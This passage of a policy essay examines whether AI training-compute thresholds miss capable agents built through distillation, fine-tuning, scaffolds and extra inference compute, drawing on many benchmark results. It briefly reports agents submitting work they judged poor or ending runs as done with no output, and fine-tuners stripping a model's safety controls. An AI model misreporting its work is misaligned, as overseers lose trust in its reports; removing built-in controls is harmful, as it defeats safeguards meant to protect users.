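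Ord has since put even more weight on inference. In *How well does RL scale?* (2025), Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mostly by teaching models to make use of longer reasoning. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord says that the growth of pre-training has stalled. That claim now looks doubtful, since EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP. But the case against the thresholds doesn't depend on whether pre-training has stalled, because a small model gains just as much from extra inference whether or not larger models are being trained.

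### Four ways to miss an agent

Suppose a company uses 10^24 FLOP to distil a small model from a much larger one and publishes the weights. Someone else fine-tunes the small model to break into computer systems, puts it in a scaffold from the internet and lets it run for a week. A regulator who looks up the model's training compute finds 10^24 FLOP. The larger model, the fine-tuning, the scaffold and the week of running all made the agent more capable, but that figure includes none of them, for a different reason in each case.

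Scaffolding uses no training compute. It changes only the software around the model, so even a very broad definition of training would exclude it. Running many copies of a model together adds no training compute either. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model. Hooker notes that regulators have not said whether to add up the compute of all the models in a system. Adding it up would help when the models are different, but a hundred copies of one model share a single training run.

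Fine-tuning does take training compute, but someone other than the developer may do it. Hooker notes that the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, are the ones best suited to further training. The original developer may never learn what people have done with them. Counting the extra compute would change the total little, since fine-tuning that takes 1% as much compute as the original training raises 10^24 FLOP to only 1.01 × 10^24. *Beyond Training* treats people who fine-tune models as a separate group from developers, deployers and users, and finds that they can remove the controls built into a model, though controls on the platform that runs it may survive.

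In distillation, much of the compute goes into training the larger model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation as a way to get comparable capabilities while staying below a threshold. Regulators could add the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's total, but they would then have to add all of it even for a tiny model trained on a few thousand of the larger model's outputs. A strong model can also help a weak one without training it, as in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, where the strong model wrote the scaffold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a model should count as above the threshold if it uses a more efficient design invented by a model that is above it.

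The week of running uses no compute until someone runs the agent. Nobody knows the total when the developer releases the model, and it differs between users, so the same weights may be harmless with a little inference compute and dangerous with a lot. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* and Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* both focus on this problem. Ord thinks the problem is more than one of measurement, because compute thresholds regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", and a limit that included inference would have to regulate uses.

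### What the critics would do instead

Some critics would keep a compute threshold but count more compute towards it or set it lower, so that regulators still have a single number they can check early. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, want to keep the thresholds and close the gaps in them. Ord suggests a second threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models whose post-training lets them benefit from a lot of inference, but concedes that it would be harder to apply. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that relying on that figure left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. Even a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would miss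 DeepSeek-V3 and both gpt-oss models.

Others would test what models can do. A good test can find a capable agent whether scaffolding, fine-tuning or inference compute made it capable, without burdening the developers of large but harmless models. Hooker would rank models on an index of several measures, including compute, and examine the top 5 to 10% each year. This cutoff would adjust as models improve, but if many models were dangerous, it would miss those ranked below it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on the capabilities that create the risks.

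Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses limits based on pre-training loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would therefore miss many of the same additions that a compute threshold misses. Ball and Ramakrishnan object more broadly that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one.

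Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company, and their sample law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. Legislators would not have to define training, and the law could reach all of the company's activities, including its small models and those it uses only internally. They cite OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. But a company that spends far less than $1 billion can also build a capable model, which is why California's expert report advised against thresholds based on company size.

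Legislators can combine these remedies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, also recommends the lower compute threshold. The hardest case for all of these remedies is someone who builds an agent from a downloaded model, spends far too little to fall under a company rule, and has no reason to submit the finished agent for testing. Regulators would have to rely on the original developer to try similar additions before publishing the weights, but the developer cannot test scaffolds written after that.

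## How much autonomy do tools and scaffolds add?

Developers cannot test a model with future scaffolds. This matters more when more of an agent's ability comes from its scaffold. Researchers measure a scaffold's contribution by keeping the model fixed and changing the software around it. The largest gain usually comes when a model that could only write text first gets a working agent loop. Replacing that loop with a better one tends to add much less, except with very small models and on long, open-ended tasks.

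### Inside the loop

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a scaffold for fixing bugs in real software projects and the effects of changing one part of it at a time. With GPT-4 Turbo, the complete scaffold solved 18% of 300 tasks from SWE-bench.

The model begins each turn by reading the current state of the task. Without tools, it sees only what someone pastes in, and a long file can make the few relevant lines hard to find. SWE-agent opens files in a window of 100 numbered lines, which the model can scroll. When the window showed the whole file instead, the success rate fell to 12.7%.

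Next, the model chooses a tool by writing a short thought and a command. Without tools, a model can describe an edit but can't make it. The design of the commands matters too. Without SWE-agent's special editing command, the success rate was 10.3%. With a search command that showed results one at a time, it was 12.0%, lower than the 15.7% with no special search command, because the model tended to go through every result and use up its budget.

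The scaffold then runs the command and returns the result, so the model can check whether its guess was right. SWE-agent also checks each edit for syntax errors. If it finds one, it discards the edit, shows the model the error and prompts it to try again.

The model also needs a record of what it has done, because its only memory of earlier steps is the text in its input. SWE-agent shortens all but the last five results to a line each, and keeping the full history lowered the success rate to 15.0%. Many newer scaffolds also have the model keep a to-do list. On bigger jobs, though, shortening the record can lower performance. In ProgramBench, where agents write whole programs from scratch, *Beyond the Model* found that compressing the history lowered two strong models' scores by 3.9 and 4.9 percentage points. The compression may have removed requirements that the models still needed.

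The agent should check its work before stopping, because models sometimes treat a job as finished when they have produced nothing. Wang and Huang (2026) ran five scaffolds on four small models, with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*. Of 357 usable runs, 127 left none of the files that the task asked for, and 85 of those ended normally, as if the job were done. Their own scaffold, Mingbird, does not stop until six automatic checks pass.

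But turning off those checks on finished work made no clear difference to Mingbird's scores. Removing a rule that stops the model from repeating itself had a much larger effect, lowering the smallest model's average score by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The loop repeats until the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or money. Yang and colleagues capped spending at $4 per task.

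### The first estimate of what additions are worth

Davidson and colleagues made the first systematic estimate of how much such additions improve a model. They sorted them into five classes and converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the increase in training compute that would have helped as much. An example from each class:

| Class | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference compute |
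|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | More than 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 times |
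| Choosing a solution | A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

The one-time cost was typically below 1% of the original training compute, although one set of cleaned scientific papers took about 10%.

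In a comparison by Davidson and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 without it on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but common estimates were 2 × 10^24 FLOP for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. If these estimates are right, an agent built on a model below the European threshold beat a plain model above it. But GPT-4 had no scaffold, and writing one short function takes little autonomy.

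That is also the survey's only firm figure for an agent scaffold. Davidson and colleagues tabulated two other scaffolds, Tree of Thoughts and Parsel, but had too little data to calculate a gain for either. They gave no figure for agents that play Minecraft or run chemistry equipment, because no plain model could serve as a comparison.

The other figures are probably too high. Researchers tend to publish comparisons that favor their methods. Some of the larger models were also easy to beat because their developers had trained them on too little data for their size. Davidson and colleagues found much smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning when they used data from newer models. And if extra training barely improves a test score, any small improvement is equivalent to an enormous increase in training. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues add that scaffolds have become much more complex since 2023,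 so the LATS figure may be a poor guide to today's agents.

### From one answer to a working agent

Early results on SWE-bench show how much a model gains from being able to act at all. In the first systems, a search program picked out files and the model wrote the fix in one go. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the 2,294 tasks this way. Yang and colleagues raised that to 12.47% with SWE-agent.

On the 300-task subset, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% of the tasks in a single response, 11% with only an ordinary command line and 18% with SWE-agent. More than half of the improvement therefore came from letting the model act and see the results, which almost any scaffold does. The rest came from SWE-agent's better tools. Each solved task cost $0.13 in a single response, $1.46 with the command line and $1.67 with SWE-agent.

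Training mattered at least as much as tools and scaffolds in those years. METR (2024) tested agents built on successive versions of GPT-4 with a mixed set of fairly easy tasks. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised the agents' performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added better prompts, better tools and more inference compute, which together had a smaller effect.

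### One model in several scaffolds

More recent comparisons start from a model that already has a working loop. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). The paper also cites differences of up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified.

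Percentage points are hard to compare with a compute threshold, but METR's formula for the chance of success offers a rough conversion. It implies that

P / (1 − P) = (h/t)^b

where P is the chance of success, h the time horizon and t the length of the task. If b = 1, doubling the horizon doubles the odds of success. The change in the odds then gives the factor by which a scaffold has lengthened the horizon:

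| Model and test | Change of scaffold | Success rate | Implied change in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-bench Lite | No loop to command line | 2.67% to 11% | 4.5 times |
| GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-bench Lite | Command line to SWE-agent | 11% to 18% | 1.8 times |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | SWE-agent to PatchPilot | 33.6% to 53.6% | 2.3 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Pro | Standard scaffold to Claude Code | 45.9% to 55.4% | 1.5 times |
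| Claude Opus 4.7, GAIA level 2 | Simple loop to planner, actor and rater | 56% to 84% | 4.1 times |

These multiples would be larger if b were below 1, and the mix of easy and hard tasks in each test probably makes them somewhat too low.

Even so, they give a sense of scale. The earlier calculation from Whitfill and colleagues' estimate put the horizon of a model at the American threshold at 4.7 times DeepSeek-V3's, and that of a model at the European threshold at about 1.6 times. A better scaffold could plausibly bring DeepSeek-V3 level with a model at the European threshold that kept the poorer scaffold. Except for the GAIA result, no swap between two working scaffolds in the table comes close to closing the American gap.

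That result comes from Starace, whose test questions require browsing, reading files and running code. The simple loop had a web browser, while the two more structured scaffolds had the same search tool and text editor as each other. Part of the 28-point gain may therefore come from the tools. The two structured scaffolds helped Opus by nearly the same amount.

Small tests also produce large score differences by chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 percentage points, but the test had only 15 tasks, so this was a difference of four tasks. When the researchers reran a Claude Sonnet agent with nothing changed, its score moved by 13 points.

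METR (2026) made the comparison most relevant to autonomy, because it measured time horizons. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the products that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models, with the same models in METR's general-purpose scaffolds. Opus used ReAct, a simple loop of acting and looking at the result. GPT-5 used Triframe, which has copies of the model suggest several actions and rate them, then carries out the best one.

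Neither Claude Code nor Codex was clearly better than the scaffold METR compared it with. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its time horizon.

The transcripts suggest one reason, which is that companies design these products for a person who checks in on the work, while METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although no user was present. Opus in Claude Code once reached the last step of its plan, found that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. METR had also already chosen scaffolds that suited each model, which left less room for improvement. The test may be too noisy to detect a gain of 1.5 times, like the one on SWE-bench Pro, but it would very likely have detected a gain of five or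 ten times.

### Which models gain most

On bug fixing, weaker models gain more from elaborate scaffolds. *Beyond the Model* collects SWE-bench Verified results in which replacing the simple mini-SWE-agent scaffold with the full-featured OpenHands added 13.6 percentage points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 for the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. The weaker model's greater room to improve doesn't fully explain the difference, because OpenHands fixed 29% of the tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed with mini-SWE-agent and only 16% of those that Claude 4 Sonnet had failed.

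Tests of reasoning over very long inputs show a similar pattern. According to *LongHarness Bench* (2026), the best scaffold raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 0% to 38.5% and GLM-5.3's from 9.5% to 42.5%, but GPT-5.6-sol's only from 60% to 68%. GLM-5.3 in its best scaffold scored about the same as GPT-5.6-sol in OpenCode (40.5%), but GPT-5.6-sol did much better with no scaffold. On one task, searching for pairs of equivalent programs, OpenCode cut GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy from 44% to zero.

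A scaffold can help a weak model most by taking over part of the work. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) built up reusable code for the routine parts of using a website. With that code, three models of different sizes each succeeded on about 45% of web tasks. With ordinary tools, gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 30% and the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B on 6.7%, probably because a small model struggles to work out the routine parts afresh each time. This is the clearest case of a scaffold making up for a smaller model, but the method needs tasks that repeat.

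Other scaffolds offer the model more options, such as planning or handing work to copies of itself, and a weak model may use them badly. *Beyond the Model* found that only the more capable Qwen and DeepSeek models did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on ProgramBench and GitTaskBench, a set of open-ended jobs that use existing code. In Starace's test, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, answered only 22.6% of the easier questions when it had to write a full plan first, about 23 percentage points less than with its best scaffold.

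Wang and Huang could not tell whether the benefit grows or shrinks with size among the smallest models. Mingbird had the highest average score at all four sizes, but only two of the four comparisons they planned in advance were statistically significant.

Scaffolds can change which model performs best if they help some models more than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different scaffolds agree on the ranking of models. Its estimates ranged from 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where the ranking stays mostly the same across scaffolds, to 0.15 on the web-browsing test OnlineMind2Web, where there is little agreement. Heim and Koessler's expectation that additions will leave the ranking of models largely unchanged therefore holds for only some kinds of task.

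### More reliable or more capable?

A scaffold can raise an agent's success rate by making it more reliable on tasks it already solves sometimes, or by enabling it to solve new ones. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects by running each task up to 128 times and counting the tasks that an agent solved at least once.

In one study, a coding agent repeatedly rewrote a scaffold for gpt-oss-20b, which was then compared with the larger gpt-oss-120b in the original scaffold. On LawBench, where the model names the criminal charges in a case, the small model beat the large one by 16 percentage points on a single attempt. With 64 attempts per task, the large model solved 60% of the tasks at least once and the small one 56%. Most of the small model's improvement came from tasks it could already solve occasionally.

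Scaffolds added more to the range of tasks the agent could solve when it could act and gather information. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps, better scaffolds raised the share of the hardest tasks that gpt-oss-120b solved at least once from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. The best of these results only equalled what the same model achieved in the original scaffold with more reasoning.

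Some apparent gains in reach come only from repairing a bad scaffold. One question in Kim and colleagues' tests asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold searched for the question, then repeated the same search, and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The improved scaffold searched for the question, then for the producer's name, which the first search had turned up, and the agent answered correctly 122 times. The model could already use the information, and any competent programmer could have fixed the search.

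A scaffold that only makes success more frequent is of little help to an attacker who can easily retry and see which attempt worked. It helps a lot when someone has only one chance, or when an agent must get many steps right in a row.

### Do the gains fade as models improve?

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the strongest model in a minimal scaffold with the best agent available at the time on SWE-bench, using models released up to October 2025. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, even the newest model in a minimal scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent. The gap then began to narrow, but AISI cannot tell whether this was because scaffolds mattered less, SWE-bench had too few hard tasks left, or scaffold builders had not yet caught up with the newest models.

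Other results on SWE-bench Verified also suggest that the gains are shrinking. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* gives a spread between scaffolds of 16 percentage points for GPT-4o, 20 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only 4 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The Opus figure covers just three scaffolds, and having so few narrows the spread. But one of them, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of code and scored 76.8%, within a percentage point of the best.

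One likely cause is that developers now train models inside scaffolds, so the models learn skills that a scaffold used to supply. DeepSeek varied the tools and formats in its training data, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the resulting model works well across several scaffolds. Other models seem to work best in particular scaffolds. On ten scenarios in *AgencyBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better in Anthropic's own scaffold than in a general one. The researchers take this as a sign that Anthropic trained the model and the scaffold to work together.

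Scaffold builders can then remove parts that a model no longer needs. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that letting Claude Opus 4.6 write code to filter its search results raised its accuracy on one web research test from 45.3% to 61.6%. timetobuildbob's *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks* notes that Anthropic also stopped dividing long coding jobs into short stages for Opus 4.6, because the model could stay on track without them.

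People then build new scaffolds for longer jobs. Anthropic built complete applications over several hours using one agent to plan, one to write code and one to evaluate the result. *Beyond the Model* tested scaffold additions one at a time on ProgramBench, using Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Helper agents for specific jobs, such as testing the program's behaviour, added 5.9 percentage points for Qwen and 4.5 for DeepSeek, while general-purpose helpers lowered both scores. All the additions together raised the scores by 7.4 and 6.2 points.

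The gain came mostly from the agent using its effort better. In one task, the agent had to recreate an existing program by running it and observing its behavior. The agent ran the program 133 times and passed 25% of the tests with the simple scaffold, compared with 43 runs and 68% with the fuller one.

The experiments in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* suggest a limit to how much of a scaffold's benefit can be trained into a model's weights. But the experiments used bracket matching and the puzzle game Sokoban, so they don't show how large the effect is for a modern agent doing real work.

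The source of a model's autonomy matters little for compute thresholds, because a model below the threshold can have either an elaborate scaffold or training that lets it work with a scaffold of just 100 lines of code. The source matters more for testing before release. On short, well-defined tasks, a recent model tested in a competent simple scaffold now performs almost as well as it would in a better one, but on long, open-ended tasks it can still do much worse. AISI warns that its cybersecurity tests, which use a simple scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens, understate what the latest models can do.

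## How much does more computation at run time add?

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the leading models have an 80% success rate on hacking tasks about 2 hours long when they can use 2.5 million tokens per task, and on tasks about 14 hours long when they can use 50 million. None of the scaffold changes in the earlier table increased this length as much as sevenfold. But AISI found that extra tokens added almost nothing on some other kinds of task.

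### Ways to use the extra computation

A model can reason for longer before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so later steps can build on earlier ones or correct them. Reinforcement learning trains models to do this well. An agent can also take more actions, such as running another test or repairing a mistake. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let single runs continue for up to 30 million tokens by having the scaffold summarise older parts of the record whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens.

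A user can run a task many times, instead of extending one run, and keep an attempt that works. This requires a checker, such as a set of software tests, to identify one.

Search combines the two approaches. The model proposes several next steps, a program scores the partial results, and the remaining compute goes to the most promising ones. AlphaGo Zero chose its moves this way.

Several agents can also work at the same time. If they work independently, this is a faster way of making repeated attempts. If they divide the job and share results, each has less to keep track of, but they also have to coordinate. Dividing the job doesn't always help. General-purpose helper agents lowered both models' scores on ProgramBench.

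### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, it succeeds at least once in a hundred attempts about 87% of the time, since all hundred fail about 13% of the time (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13). It has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 35 attempts. METR (2026) describes a measure of cost that divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. If each attempt costs $10, a success costs $500 on average.

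To benefit from repeated attempts, the agent or its user must be able to recognise a successful one. This is easy when a program has to pass tests or a stolen password has to open an account. Without such a check, a common method is to take the most frequent answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 2% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time. A vote over a hundred attempts will almost certainly choose the wrong answer, and more attempts make that more certain. Brown and colleagues (2024), whom METR quotes, found that voting and automatic scoring stopped helping beyond several hundred attempts.

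The formula also overestimates the success rate when attempts fail for the same reason. An agent might succeed 4% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. Its average is still 2%, but with a hundred attempts at each, it would solve only about 49% of the tasks.

Real systems show this pattern. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, solved over 15% of problems with a thousand attempts and over 30% with a million, according to a paper that METR quotes. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved practically all of them with a million attempts. METR found a similar pattern with GPT-5, which failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon.

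Restarting is also a poor way to reach much longer tasks. Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, studied models of several sizes distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on arithmetic and algorithmic problems. The chance of success fell roughly exponentially with the size of the problem, which one can write as

p = e^(−n/s)

where n is the problem's size and s is a constant for each model. An even chance of success then takes about 5 attempts when n is twice s, 100 when it is five times s, and 15,000 when it is ten times s. Larger models had a larger s, though it grew more slowly than the number of parameters.

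In one long run, an agent can fix a mistake and keep the rest of its work, so its token use grows much more slowly. AISI examined the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. It describes the tokens needed as roughly proportional to the time a skilled person takes, although its examples rise faster than that, from thousands of tokens for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's.

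### Early estimates of the exchange rate

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated how much training a developer could save by using more computation at run time. They expected the rate to depend on the task:

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Reduction in training compute for the same performance |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
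| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks where checking and failing are both cheap | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

A tenfold saving would let DeepSeek-V3 match a model above the European threshold, and a hundredfold saving would let it match one above the American threshold. But Villalobos and Atkinson had seen the savings in the last row only in programming problems and formal proofs. They also expected combining methods to save at most a factor of 100 to 1,000 in most cases, because the methods often help in the same way.

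More computation at run time can also stop making up for less training as agents get stronger. Villalobos and Atkinson trained agents to play the board game Hex, using the same kind of search as AlphaGo Zero. Among weaker players, about 40 times more search made up for ten times less training. Near perfect play, extra search no longer replaced training, and an agent needed both.

In 2024, Snell and colleagues found that a model could match one 14 times larger by adapting its use of run-time compute to the difficulty of each question, according to *Test-Time Compute Scaling*. The model could use a scoring model to search among partial answers, or change how it generated its answers. A model 14 times larger takes 14 times as much compute to train on the same number of tokens.

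Brown and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. On several tests, coverage rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of attempts grew tenfold, up to 10,000 times the starting number, so each gain took about ten times as much computation as the one before.

Ruiloba Portilla's more recent comparison also includes a test of reasoning over long documents. Models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed about ten times more tokens to match models trained with 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP on this test, which agrees with the first row of the table. None of these studies measured agents that work for hours.

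### Larger budgets for agents

McFadyen and colleagues, who work at AISI, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual on five tests. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. The researchers also worked out what would happen if they split the largest budget among ten shorter runs:

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised to | Gain, in percentage points | Success with one long run | Success with ten shorter runs |
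|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line jobs) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

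The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The figures for ten runs apply only if a checker can identify a successful run, which is an optimistic assumption for medical advice.

The gains on software tests look small partly because evaluators already use large token budgets for them. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software tests by about 25%. Beyond that, the models mostly stopped producing new answers. When McFadyen and colleagues did not tell the models whether their answers were right, 92% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. METR similarly found that giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its time horizon. METR's original method also assumes that agents get enough tokens for their success rate to level off.

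By contrast, all ten models that AISI tested on 71 short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and about 8% of the tasks required more than 10 million tokens. AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

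Feedback is probably one reason for the difference. An agent that tries to break into a system usually finds out at once whether the attempt worked, so it can keep trying. McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect of feedback by telling models whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers then added 25.2 percentage points, compared with 9.3 when the models had to judge their own answers. In practice, a model working on an expert question rarely has someone to tell it whether its answer is right and let it try again.

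Real attacks are also harder than AISI's simulations, which have no active defenders. An agent can fail a hundred times in a simulation without penalty, but that many failed attempts might alert a real company's security team.

Very large token budgets can also help with software work. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs. The model made progress that earlier models could not, on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

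On the hacking tasks, using 20 times more tokens made the horizon seven times longer. As a rough conversion based on Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, a developer would need about 75 times more training compute to get the same gain (7^(1/0.45) ≈ 75). The extra tokens would therefore replace much more training compute than Villalobos and Atkinson expected for most tasks. Multiplying DeepSeek-V3's training compute by 75 would put it well past the American threshold.

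The conversion is probably too generous. The longest of these hacking tasks takes people 12 hours, according to AISI, so the 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. AISI also estimated the horizon at small budgets by ignoring successes that came after the cutoff. In a comment on *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt objects to METR's similar cost curves because they show how an agent performs when stopped early, and an agent set up to work cheaply might do better. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate also comes from a different set of tasks, at a 50% success rate.

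Weaker models may not be able to use so many tokens. McFadyen and colleagues say newer models gain more from big budgets mainly because they solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress early. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* says that AISI's strongest models were still improving at 100 million tokens, while weaker ones stalled. GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, was one of those that stalled.

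This supports the case for compute thresholds, but it may not hold for long. The same article cites an Anthropic report that GLM-5.3, the next version, builds working attacks about as often as Claude Mythos Preview on one public test. Mythos Preview was among the strongest models AISI had tested that spring.

### Gains beyond the budget used in training

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, uses the term "compute extrapolation" for cases where a model's performance keeps rising as it uses more tokens than it did in training. Other models stall. For example, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason with up to 100,000 tokens per task may gain nothing from the extra tokens when run with a million, because it never learned to use so many.

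A single enormous training task should not move the boundary, because a model learns little from one example. Tillman therefore sets the boundary, N, so that 99% of the training compute goes to tasks that use at most N operations each, and uses two numbers to describe what happens beyond N.

The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If N corresponds to 100,000 tokens and the gains stop at 2 million, the ceiling is 20. The slope shows how well the earlier trend continues. If f is the curve that fits performance below N, then performance at a larger amount of compute C is

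f(N) + slope × [f(C) − f(N)]

Suppose a model's score rose by 10 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, up to 100,000. Continuing that trend to 10 million tokens would add another 20 points. If the score rises by only 10 points, half the predicted gain, the slope is 0.5. A slope of zero means that tokens beyond the training budget don't improve the score.

Tillman believes that the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, had a slope of about zero, and that developers began to overcome this only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. *e3*, a 2025 paper on training models to explore, supports the first claim, finding that most reasoning models of the time did not improve when run beyond the budget used in training. One way to make them improve was to train them to try several ideas and check each one before answering.

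The timing fits AISI's results, since models from November 2025 onwards made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. This evidence is indirect, because a usual testing budget is not the same as a training budget. Developers seldom publish how much compute they use per task in training, so outsiders can't calculate either of Tillman's numbers.

Tillman expects high ceilings where a model can recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics and hacking, and thinks some may be a thousand or even a million times the training budget. With compute extrapolation, extra tokens keep helping beyond the training budget, so users can get abilities that never appeared in training by running the model with more tokens. If extra tokens stop helping at the training budget, the developer has already seen the model work at every budget that matters.

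### How developers divide their compute

Developers use their computers to train models, run research experiments and serve users. If a growing share of their computing goes to serving users, training compute describes less of what they do. Good figures for the split are scarce. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the largest developers' total compute but does not divide it between these uses. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company's computing power grew about fourfold each year.

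Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log every job on their chips and publish how they divide their compute. They give two hypothetical reports as examples. In one, a company uses 66% of its compute for research and development that makes models more capable. In the other, a company that has agreed to slow down uses 20% for this and 51% to serve customers.

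Indirect signs suggest that compute is shifting towards running models. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI links the growing demand for leading models especially to coding and agents, which use many tokens. But developers are also expanding their research, so a rise in use does not prove that running models takes a larger share of compute. Reinforcement learning also blurs the line between training and running models, since much of the training time is spent generating attempts.

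The trend towards smaller models, which are cheaper to run, is another sign. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models shrank by about half every 15 months relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute if running them cost nothing.

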